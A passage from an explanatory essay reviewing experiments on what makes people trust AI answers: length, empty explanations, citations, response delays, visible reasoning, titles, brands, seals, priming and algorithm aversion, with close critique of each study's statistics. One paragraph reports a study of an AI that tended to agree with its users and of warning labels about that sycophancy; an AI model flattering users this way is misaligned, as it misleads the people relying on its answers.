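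Longer answers also tend to win outside the laboratory. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed about 80,000 votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better answer. An answer 2.7 times as long was 13.9 percentage points more likely to win. This is only a correlation, and some of the longer answers were presumably better.

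A longer explanation contains more claims, which gives a reader more chances to catch a false one. The extra length provides evidence about accuracy only if the reader checks some of those claims against an outside source or against one another.

### Empty explanations

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the classic experiment on empty reasons, in which someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. The table shows the share who agreed.

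| Reason given | Five pages | Twenty pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

"Because I have to make copies" is an empty reason for using a photocopier, since everyone who uses one has to make copies. Langer and colleagues called such reasons "placebic". For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as a real one. They argued that people respond to the familiar pattern of a request followed by a reason, without weighing the reason. When the favour was larger, people paid attention and the empty reason had no effect.

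Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people tried a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanation for the recommendations, another got an empty one and the third got a real one. People given empty explanations reported about as much trust as those given real ones. With only about ten people in each group, however, the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference. It also measured reported trust, whereas Langer measured what people did.

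Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, empty explanations strongly raised agreement with an AI classifier. In the other, they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither informative nor random explanations raised stated trust, and adding an explanation to the most accurate classifier lowered it. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found higher trust scores with every explanation format it tested. These results are too inconsistent to predict how an empty explanation will affect trust in a new product.

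Tests of what people learn distinguish real explanations from empty ones better than trust ratings do. *Beyond Satisfaction* follows earlier research by the same team, in which people given explanations with useful content did better on tests about chess puzzles than those given empty ones.

An empty explanation contains nothing to check, so even careful reading can't turn it into evidence. A user can recognize one by asking whether the same words would fit a different answer. For example, "We chose this meal because it suits your profile" could accompany any meal, while "You have had 20 grams of protein today and this has 30" fits only meals with 30 grams of protein, and the user can check both numbers. If the system offers only empty explanations, the user has to ask for a reason they can check or ignore the explanation.

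### Explanations that have content

Most explanations aren't empty, but even real ones can fail to help people notice an AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) did much to end researchers' long-held hope that they would. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

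The recommendations in that study came from specialised classifiers, and human experts wrote some of the explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked whether a chatbot's fluent prose would have the same effect. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no style questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were right, and each came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

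| What came with the answer | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Acceptance gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first row looks odd because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Theta's wrong answers therefore tended to match what participants already believed.

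Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong ones by 4.6. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues stress the second increase, and they are right that explanations increased overreliance. But by the same figures, explanations also raised overall accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, even though the model was wrong half the time. The researchers report no significant difference between the two increases, so explanations may simply have raised acceptance of all answers, with the small gain in accuracy due to chance.

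The explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When answers had no sources, adding an explanation lowered the share who wanted to ask one from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers and from 65.3% to 27.6% for wrong answers, where follow-up questions would have been most useful.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, other features of those questions could explain part of the difference.

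In this experiment, only wrong answers came with contradictions, so noticing one was evidence that the answer was wrong. In the experiment with the companion video, by contrast, self-contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones. A reader can find the contradiction in the Brazil explanation with one division, yet most people who received a contradictory explanation still accepted the answer.

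### Citations

A citation points to a source outside the chatbot, but it can raise trust even when nobody follows it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had about 300 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations relevant to the answer, while others saw citations that the researchers took at random from earlier participants' questions.

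Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10, averaging 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

The abstract adds that trust rose even when the citations were random, but this is the paper's weakest claim. In the researchers' statistical model, citations added 0.39 points of trust, but random ones added 0.27 points less, which puts them only about 0.13 points ahead of no citations. With roughly 870 answers that had random citations and 1,064 that had none, chance could easily produce a difference that small, and Ding and colleagues don't report a test of it. They did compare answers whose random citations participants had checked with answers that had no citations, and found no significant difference in trust (7.55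 and 7.73). So citations raised trust, but it is unclear whether random ones did.

Even the relevant citations were weaker evidence than they appeared to be. The team entered the chatbot's finished answer into a search engine and attached the top results, so the chatbot had not used those pages to write the answer. Searching for the text of a false answer can also return pages on the right subject.

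Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%). Checking meant hovering the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address, so participants read a cited page at most that often, and probably less. In the Theta experiment, participants clicked on at least one source for 26% of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the same researchers observed 16 people thinking aloud, the rate was 64%, presumably because people check more when they are being watched.

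How much a link helps a user judge an answer depends on whether the user opens it. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and the pages it cites support 80% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If a user opens the page and finds that it supports the answer, the odds that the answer is right increase by a factor of 8, and the probability rises from 70% to about 95%. If the page doesn't support the answer, the probability falls to about 34%. But if every answer has a link, the probability stays at 70% for a user who never opens one, however scholarly the links look.

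An unopened link could still carry some evidence of accuracy if other people opened it. A publisher whose references are often false may get caught, so readers benefit from checks they don't make themselves. This works much less well for a chatbot than for a printed encyclopedia. Thousands of people see the same encyclopedia reference, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and often nobody else will see that answer with that link. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also cite research in which popular AI search tools often made statements that their sources did not support.

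In their own experiment, the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and they were the only addition that increased acceptance of right answers while reducing acceptance of wrong ones. Adding sources to a bare answer raised overall accuracy by about 8 points, compared with 3 for adding an explanation. Some of this benefit came from people who read the sources. When Theta was wrong, participants who had clicked on a source still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who left the sources unopened and 19.5% when there were none. Since participants chose whether to click, those who did may already have been warier.

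After opening a cited page, the user still has to find the passage that bears on the claim, decide whether it supports the claim, and consider whether its author is in a position to know. Doing this for every sentence of a long answer is a lot of work.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface for scientists that breaks an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each one with evidence in the source papers, and flags claims that have no support. In a test with 26 researchers, people trusted the AI less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of its text when they edited it. The team attributes this to short time and the tiring work of editing against the evidence. The sample was too small to rule out a modest change in behaviour, but lower trust clearly didn't lead to a large one.

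### Waiting and watching

People also judge an answer by how much work seems to have gone into it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe experiments by Buell and Norton (2011) with simulated travel and dating websites. Visitors who watched a display of the site searching valued the service more than visitors who got identical results at once. Buell and Norton called this the labour illusion. Changing the number of sites searched did not raise the value visitors placed on the service.

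A chatbot can appear to be working by showing a spinner or a pulsing cursor, pausing, or revealing its answer word by word. *Watching AI Think* (2026) mentions a study in which a brain icon and statements of what the chatbot believed strengthened people's sense that the system was behaving as expected.

Studies of pauses before an AI's answer have had conflicting results. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with help from GPT-4o, whose answers started after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers as less useful than the 9-second group did. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they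 trusted the information, how many prompts they sent or how often they copied the text.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 14% wondered whether something was wrong with the connection or the model.

By contrast, an older study by Efendić and colleagues (2020), summarised by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, found that people judged an algorithm's predictions as less accurate, and relied on them less, when it produced them slowly. The proposed reason is that people expect prediction to be easy for a computer, so they don't give it credit for taking longer.

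Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that when traffic slowed down a chatbot that was already writing its answer on compar:IA, the answer did not win detectably more or fewer votes. Their estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from doubling the wait. Doubling the wait did lower the chance that people asked a second question, by about 1.3 points from a base of 23%.

Whether visitors saw the answer being written mattered a great deal. To save money, the website sometimes reused a stored answer when a visitor typed a question that the same model had answered before. A random draw decided between the stored answer, which typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, and a new one that appeared as the model wrote it. Reuse lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points.

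Visitors also cast decisive votes on both forms of 265 texts. The same text won 57% of those votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors more often called the instant version incorrect (by 7.0 points) and superficial (by 12.2), and less often called it complete (by 23.2).

Part of the penalty for instant answers probably came from the contrast with a competing answer that was still being written. When both answers were instant, they still drew fewer thumbs-up, but the drop was about half as large. The study can't show whether people were rewarding apparent effort or found gradual text easier to read. Preferring one answer to another also isn't the same as accepting it, though calling a text incorrect is fairly close to judging its accuracy.

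These results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies differed in what was delayed or judged. Tan's team delayed the first word, traffic on compar:IA slowed the whole answer, and Efendić's participants judged predictions. Tan's team found the same pattern in writing and advice tasks, which doesn't support the guess that people give credit for a pause when the task seems to need thought, although both tasks seem to call for some thinking.

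A delay can be evidence of accuracy when a model uses the time to reason and reasoning makes it more accurate. But the user has to know what caused the delay, since a busy server can produce the same wait and a designer can add a pause to any answer. Testing a system's fast and slow modes on questions with known answers shows which mode makes fewer errors. After that, knowing which mode produced an answer is better evidence of its accuracy than how long the answer took.

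### Visible reasoning

Many AI systems now display the reasoning that came before an answer, or a summary of it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how this display affects users who know something the AI doesn't. Their 752 participants decided whether to hire fictional job candidates, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", another saw brief reasoning, and the third saw longer reasoning that reached the recommendation by three routes.

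In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had information on a candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also learned how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, which was the most important factor. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this information.

| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Spinner only | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
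| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Extra information that the AI lacked | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

In the rounds where people had the best grounds to overrule the AI, they agreed with it about 4 points more when they saw its reasoning. Long reasoning raised agreement no more than brief reasoning did, which fits poorly with the finding that longer explanations raise confidence. Further lines of argument may add little once the first has persuaded people.

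The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the spinner group, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. That probably explains part of the difference, but they also say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds. Because the reasoning groups started higher, they had less room to improve, so their smaller gains exaggerate the harm.

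*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether visible reasoning helps people reject errors. The study had five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave each person eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had solved four of the eight correctly.

| What came with the answer | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Acceptance gap |
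| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the table, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The gap between the two was as wide as with two-sided arguments. These results don't support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces made people accept more answers regardless of correctness and that only two-sided arguments really helped them tell right from wrong. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the change in a gap has a standard error of roughly 10 points, and the experiment can't rank the displays.

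When participants rated a reasoning trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of those judgments were correct. They rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards.

Evidence from other experiments is also concerning but inconclusive. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning, most participants said they trusted an answer more when they understood how the model had reached it, but some grew more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly checking itself.

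Readers could use visible reasoning as evidence by looking for mistakes in it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well they do this. Each of 800 people read one chain of reasoning about a moral situation shown in a picture and a short text. Some chains were sound, and the researchers planted an error in the rest. When asked directly whether there was an error, participants reported one in 69% of chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those that left out a crucial step. They also reported an error in 16% of the sound chains.

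Park and colleagues emphasise that trust was more closely related to agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82) than to the quality of the reasoning. But quality also affected trust, which averaged 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning, 2.86 for reasoning with omissions, 2.33 for contradictory reasoning and 2.22 for reasoning with invented details. Omissions lowered trust least, and they were the most common fault when the team examined reasoning that models produce in ordinary use. Outside an experiment, nobody asks users whether the reasoning contains errors, so they probably catch fewer.

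A displayed chain of reasoning can help users check an answer even though it may not show how the model reached it, but some critics think this mismatch makes the chain worthless to users. The mismatch is a serious problem for someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether this answer is right. If the starting facts are true and each step follows, the conclusion is right however the model arrived at it. The user has to check those facts and steps, and then ask what the chain leaves out, which Park's participants found hardest. Asking the chatbot for the best case against its own answer might help with that.

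## Expert titles, brand names and official-looking marks

A health app may introduce itself as a doctor, a chatbot may carry a famous company's logo, and an AI financial adviser may display a certificate. Users often see such labels before they read an answer, so they read it expecting a certain level of competence.

Bayes' rule helps show when a label such as an expert title changes whether a user accepts an answer. Suppose a user expects an assistant to be right 60% of the time, then gets a rather implausible answer, and such answers are twice as common among wrong answers as among right ones. The odds that it is right fall from 3:2 to 3:4, or 43%, and the user rejects it. If a title had led the user to expect 80% accuracy, the odds would be 2:1, or 67%, and the user would accept it. If the answer were of a kind ten times as common among wrong answers, the chances would be 13% without the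 title and 29% with it, and the user would reject it either way. Labels should therefore matter most when users can't judge the content well.

### Experts and algorithms

Researchers disagree about whether people give more weight to advice from humans or from algorithms. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that the result tended to depend on how each experiment described the human. The human was usually a doctor or another expert in studies where people favoured human advice, and just another participant in studies where they favoured the algorithm.

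Hou and Jung tested whether they could reverse the preference by changing only the descriptions. Participants estimated a number between 0 and 100, such as the percentage of purple in a mixed colour, then saw an adviser's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the suggestion:

influence = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer)

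In the first experiment, one adviser was another worker from the same online platform and the other was an AI with a name like "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System". Both had supposedly scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. The AI had more influence than the worker (0.57 against 0.45). In the second experiment, the human advisers were a group of experts with long experience in art education, and the algorithm combined answers from several online workers. The experts had more influence than the algorithm (0.58 against 0.45).

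A third experiment compared six descriptions:

| Adviser | Influence | Perceived expertise (3 to 21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group of experts with long experience | 0.69 | 17.2 |
| Named AI that outscored most participants | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| Randomly picked computer | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| Algorithm combining workers' answers | 0.51 | 15.5 |
| Randomly picked person | 0.44 | 12.6 |
| Online worker who outscored most participants | 0.41 | 14.0 |

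The description mattered more for human advisers than for machines. Influence varied by 28 percentage points among the three humans and by 10 among the three machines, and none of the differences between machines was significant. Participants also seem to have made little use of an adviser's record, the most direct evidence of accuracy. The worker who had outscored most participants had no more influence than someone picked at random, while an AI with the same record had 20 points more influence.

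None of these advisers existed. The software took each participant's first answer and added or subtracted a random number from 6 to 9. If it added as often as it subtracted, following the advice made estimates slightly worse on average. For someone whose first answers are typically off by 15, moving 69% of the way to the suggestion would raise the typical error to about 15.9, and moving 41% would raise it to about 15.3. The harm is small because the suggestions were close to the first answers. The design measures how readily people follow an adviser, but it doesn't test whether a title makes them worse at rejecting bad advice.

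The results also come from a minority of the people recruited. Hou and Jung kept 47 of 120 participants in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. Under rules set in advance, they excluded most of the others for failing attention checks or moving the slider in implausible ways, but the effect may differ among people who pay less attention. Hou and Jung's conclusion that perceived expertise explains the differences in influence is plausible. However, participants rated each adviser's expertise after using its suggestions, so some may have rated an adviser as more expert because they had already followed it.

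### Medical titles

Doctors have to pass examinations to earn their title, and a licensing board can stop them from practising. But a developer can add "Dr." to any chatbot's name in a few seconds, so the title normally gives no evidence that the chatbot is generally accurate or that a particular answer is correct.

A title such as "doctor" would be some evidence of accuracy if only developers who had tested their systems on medical cases used it. An instruction to act as a doctor might also make a model's answers better or worse. A developer can check this by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the instruction.

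There is little direct evidence on how a medical title affects reliance on an AI, since the experts in Hou and Jung's study were presented as human. Hou and Jung do describe research by Bigman and Gray (2018) on attitudes to moral decisions made by people and machines. In most of those studies, people preferred the human decision-maker. The preference reversed when "Dr. Jones" had a 75% success rate and a computer system called HealthComp had a 95% rate. A large, clearly stated difference in accuracy can evidently outweigh a title, but chatbots rarely display their success rates.

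California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, restricts the use of health-care titles in AI systems. State law already barred people from using terms or letters that imply a health-care licence they don't have. The new law applies those rules to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality. It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed person is providing the AI's advice. Licensing boards can enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation.

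The law regulates what an app claims to be, regardless of its accuracy, so an app that poses as a licensed doctor can break it even if its advice is excellent. This limits what the law can achieve, since an app with a plain name can comply while giving terrible advice. But it also makes enforcement easier, because a board can read the words on the screen without first measuring how often the system is wrong. The law also helps preserve the value of a real doctor's title as evidence. A chatbot can still speak in an authoritative tone, and because the law refers to terms, letters and phrases, it applies less clearly to a picture of someone in a white coat.

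### Company names

Few experiments put different company names on identical AI answers and measure which answers people accept. Anderl and colleagues found that removing the names Alexa and ChatGPT from their passages made no difference to the results. However, their participants rated credibility, and the comparison can't show whether a respected company's name does better than a distrusted one's. Hou and Jung's named AI had slightly more influence than an unnamed computer (0.61 against 0.56), but the difference was not significant, and the named AI also came with a good record.

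A company's name can be evidence about a system, while a chatbot's medical title usually isn't, because a company with a long record of accurate products has probably learned how to test them and has a reputation to lose. But its logo appears above both right and wrong answers, so the logo can't help the user find the errors.

A reputation earned by one product also may not fully apply to another. A company that makes excellent phones may release a poor chatbot, and models from one company can differ a lot. In the tests of confident wording by Tao and colleagues, for instance, GPT-5 mini's tone was a far better indicator of whether its answers were right than GPT-5's was. A company may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Test results for the current model are therefore better evidence of accuracy than the brand.

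### Seals and certificates

A seal from an independent auditor is the sort of "expensive" cue that Liao and Sundar want the industry to favour. A seal that a developer made itself provides no evidence of accuracy, but users may not be able to tell the two apart by looking.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond to seals. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group was offered an AI adviser called FinBot, with no information about its quality. A second group was told that FinBot had a certificate from TÜV, a German organisation best known for inspecting cars, which did not yet certify AI systems. A third was told that FinBot had been formally verified, meaning that there was a mathematical proof that the program had a certain property.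 The last group was offered a certified human adviser.

| | No quality information | Certified AI | Verified AI | Human adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Average sum invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median sum invested | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |

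Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust or the sum invested. The paper's title includes the question of whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and the abstract cites the higher median for the verified adviser, but the difference was also not significant in a test suited to such uneven data (p = 0.42). A moderate effect is still possible, since a rough 95% interval for the effect of verification on the average investment runs from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000.

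The proof did make participants feel that they understood the adviser better, although Tausch and colleagues say such a proof is as opaque to non-experts as the AI itself. A user who feels well informed may see less need to ask questions, though the study did not test this.

The experiment may understate the effect of an ordinary seal. The description of the certified adviser warned that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and a company's advertising would probably leave that out. Participants also had no money of their own at stake.

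People's lack of response isn't necessarily good news. A genuine certificate or proof would give them a reason to rely on the system more, and ignoring it could lead to underreliance. How much more they should rely on it depends on what the certifier or the proof has established. Tausch and colleagues give this example of a property that a verifier could prove:

for every client x: if x is risk-averse, the portfolio recommended to x is low-risk

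A proof covers every possible input, so it is stronger than a test on a sample of clients. It also provides evidence about individual answers, because a cautious client can be sure that a particular recommendation meets the program's definition of low risk. But it doesn't establish that the investment will make money or that the definition of risk is sensible. An ordinary certificate usually provides evidence only about the system as a whole, and perhaps only about how the company built it.

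A seal can be real evidence of one quality, but users may also take it as evidence of qualities that nobody checked. Tausch and colleagues cite a study of online shopping by Houston and Taylor (1999), in which a seal meant to certify a website's business and security practices led consumers to expect better products.

Earlier research on seals and trust had mixed results. Tausch and colleagues review one study in which seals on shopping websites raised trust and another in which they had no effect. Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found that certification labels did not increase trust in AI, while *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites a study in which AI trust labels did. Yet in a survey, about 71% of investors who had used a robo-advisor said certification was very important when choosing a financial adviser. Tausch's experiment suggests that such answers do not reliably predict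 how people will respond to a seal.

One proposed explanation for the mixed results is a "trust tipping point". Tausch and colleagues describe it as a threshold above which a label adds no trust, because people already find the system trustworthy enough. *Bridging the Communication Gap* describes it as a theory that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and lose their effect when trustworthiness is very low or very high. The two versions differ on systems that people strongly distrust, which are the ones for which a dishonest company would most want a seal. A good test would put the same seal on systems with low, moderate and high reputations, and vary whether their answers are right.

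A label can also be just a flattering word. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made people see the AI as more benevolent and easier to use, but did not significantly change their judgments of three driving-related scenarios.

### Being told what an AI is like

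People learn what to expect from an AI from advertising, news stories and introductory screens before they use it. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, tested how much such descriptions matter. They told each of 310 participants that a mental-health chatbot cared about their wellbeing, that it had no motives, or that it would try to manipulate them. Participants then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. The chatbot was built on the language model GPT-3 for 160 people and was a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, for the other 150, but neither version changed with the description.

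The supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* gives these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: gave effective advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
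| ELIZA: gave effective advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

With GPT-3, the caring description raised trust by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with the manipulative one, but by only about 0.3 compared with the neutral one. With roughly 53 people per group, the smaller difference could be due to chance. The caring description had a clearer effect on how empathetic and effective the chatbot seemed.

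None of the descriptions made up for ELIZA's poor responses. Participants found it repetitive and often nonsensical, and after half an hour of use, a sentence about its caring nature made little difference. This fits the earlier example, in which the user rejects a very implausible answer whatever the title.

People were also less willing to believe the bad description than the good one. MIT News, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. Axios, in *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023), puts the second figure at 24%. By either account, most of those warned that the chatbot was manipulative rejected the warning after using it.

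Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that users' beliefs about a chatbot can change the conversation as well as their impression of it. When the chatbot ran on GPT-3, its messages grew more positive over time with people who thought it caring and more negative with people who thought it manipulative. If describing a chatbot as caring makes users friendlier, and the model becomes friendlier in response, the description could become partly true. But the researchers grouped these conversations by what participants believed afterwards rather than by what they had been told, so some participants may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation had gone badly.

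### Expecting help from an AI that isn't there

A description can raise expectations even when there is no AI at all. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) applied an idea from medicine, where patients may feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. In their first experiment, 255 people solved the same 20 word puzzles, and nothing adjusted the difficulty for anyone. Some expected no help, some thought software would adjust the difficulty to their errors, and some thought an AI would adjust it by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam.

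People who believed in the error-based system expected to do better than the group with no help (effect size r = 0.24) and still rated their performance higher afterwards (r = 0.17). The more elaborate webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Neither story significantly changed how many puzzles people solved. In a second experiment, 100 people each tried both the webcam system and no system. They rated their own performance higher with the webcam story, but again did not make fewer errors.

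Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, ran a similar test with an ordinary computer mouse. "AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a product contains or what that AI can do. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets with the same mouse three times, believing once that it had no AI, once that an AI was predicting and smoothing their movements, and once that an AI was guiding it with signals from a sensor on their hand.

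Expected performance rose from 3.6 out of 7 without the supposed AI to about 5.6 with either version of it. Speed, accuracy and workload ratings did not differ significantly, and neither did usability in the more suitable test. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that just labelling a product "AI-assisted" can inflate expectations. But the students saw much more than a label. The researchers staged a connection to a real AI service, including a fake setup error, and asked the students how well they expected to do compared with the other setups. Asking for that comparison is likely to make people favour the version with AI.

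Even telling people that an AI harms performance may not remove their high expectations of it. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told some participants that an AI had worsened earlier users' performance and increased their stress, and told others that it had helped. The 64 participants did a letter-recognition task with the imaginary AI switched "on" and "off". They estimated their scores before and after the task, and these estimates averaged 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. The description made no detectable difference.

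Participants did slightly better with the AI supposedly on, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% of answers right instead of 89.4%. Kloft and colleagues attribute this to a placebo effect. But only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI, and they improved no more than the others, which is hard to explain if belief caused the improvement. In an online follow-up, some participants had to show that they understood the negative description. They no longer expected to be more accurate with the AI, but they still expected to be faster.

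These experiments concern expectations about help with a task, so they can't show whether people would accept more wrong answers. A more relevant study by Leffrang and Mueller, summarised by von Felten and colleagues, found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much of its advice they took.

An accurate warning can also change attitudes without having much effect on behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an AI that tended to agree with them, with either no label or one of three warning labels. A label disclosing this tendency lowered trust in the AI's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.18. A label describing the effects of such agreement had similar results, while a basic notice that the system was an AI had no detectable effect. All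 three labels had at most a limited effect on how much the AI influenced people. The warnings about agreement gave users real evidence about the system, but people still felt just as understood and cared for by it.

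## Letting users make small adjustments

A forecasting program can let users move its forecast up or down a little before it is final. Like a name or a logo, this option, called adjustability, is not evidence of accuracy. But it lets users change the forecast itself, so it can affect decisions even among people who would have used the program anyway.

Researchers who study adjustability mostly worry that users will refuse a system that would serve them well, whereas critics of humanlike names and expert titles are mostly concerned about users trusting a system too much.

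### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm known to err, even when it errs less than people do. In this research, an algorithm is any fixed procedure for turning evidence into a forecast, including a simple statistical formula. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and reported experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones. Most people chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. After watching it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose the human, even if they had also seen the model do better. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

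One proposed reason people are reluctant to rely on algorithms is that they expect any algorithm to err sometimes but believe a human could get everything right. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a review by Burton and colleagues that lists five causes of this reluctance, including false expectations of algorithms and a perceived lack of control over them.

Algorithm aversion is a form of underreliance, so adjustability could improve decisions by countering it.

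### Choosing an imperfect model

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested letting users make small adjustments to a model's predictions. In the first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a national mathematics test. They saw nine facts about each student and could also use a statistical model based on the same facts. The researchers told everyone that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less, and the bonus fell by $1 for every further 5 percentiles.

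Before starting, most participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. Some could use the model's forecasts only if they left them unchanged. Others could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule any 10 of the 20. The second study repeated the task online with 816 people and tighter limits.

| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 2 |
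| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | n/a |
| Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
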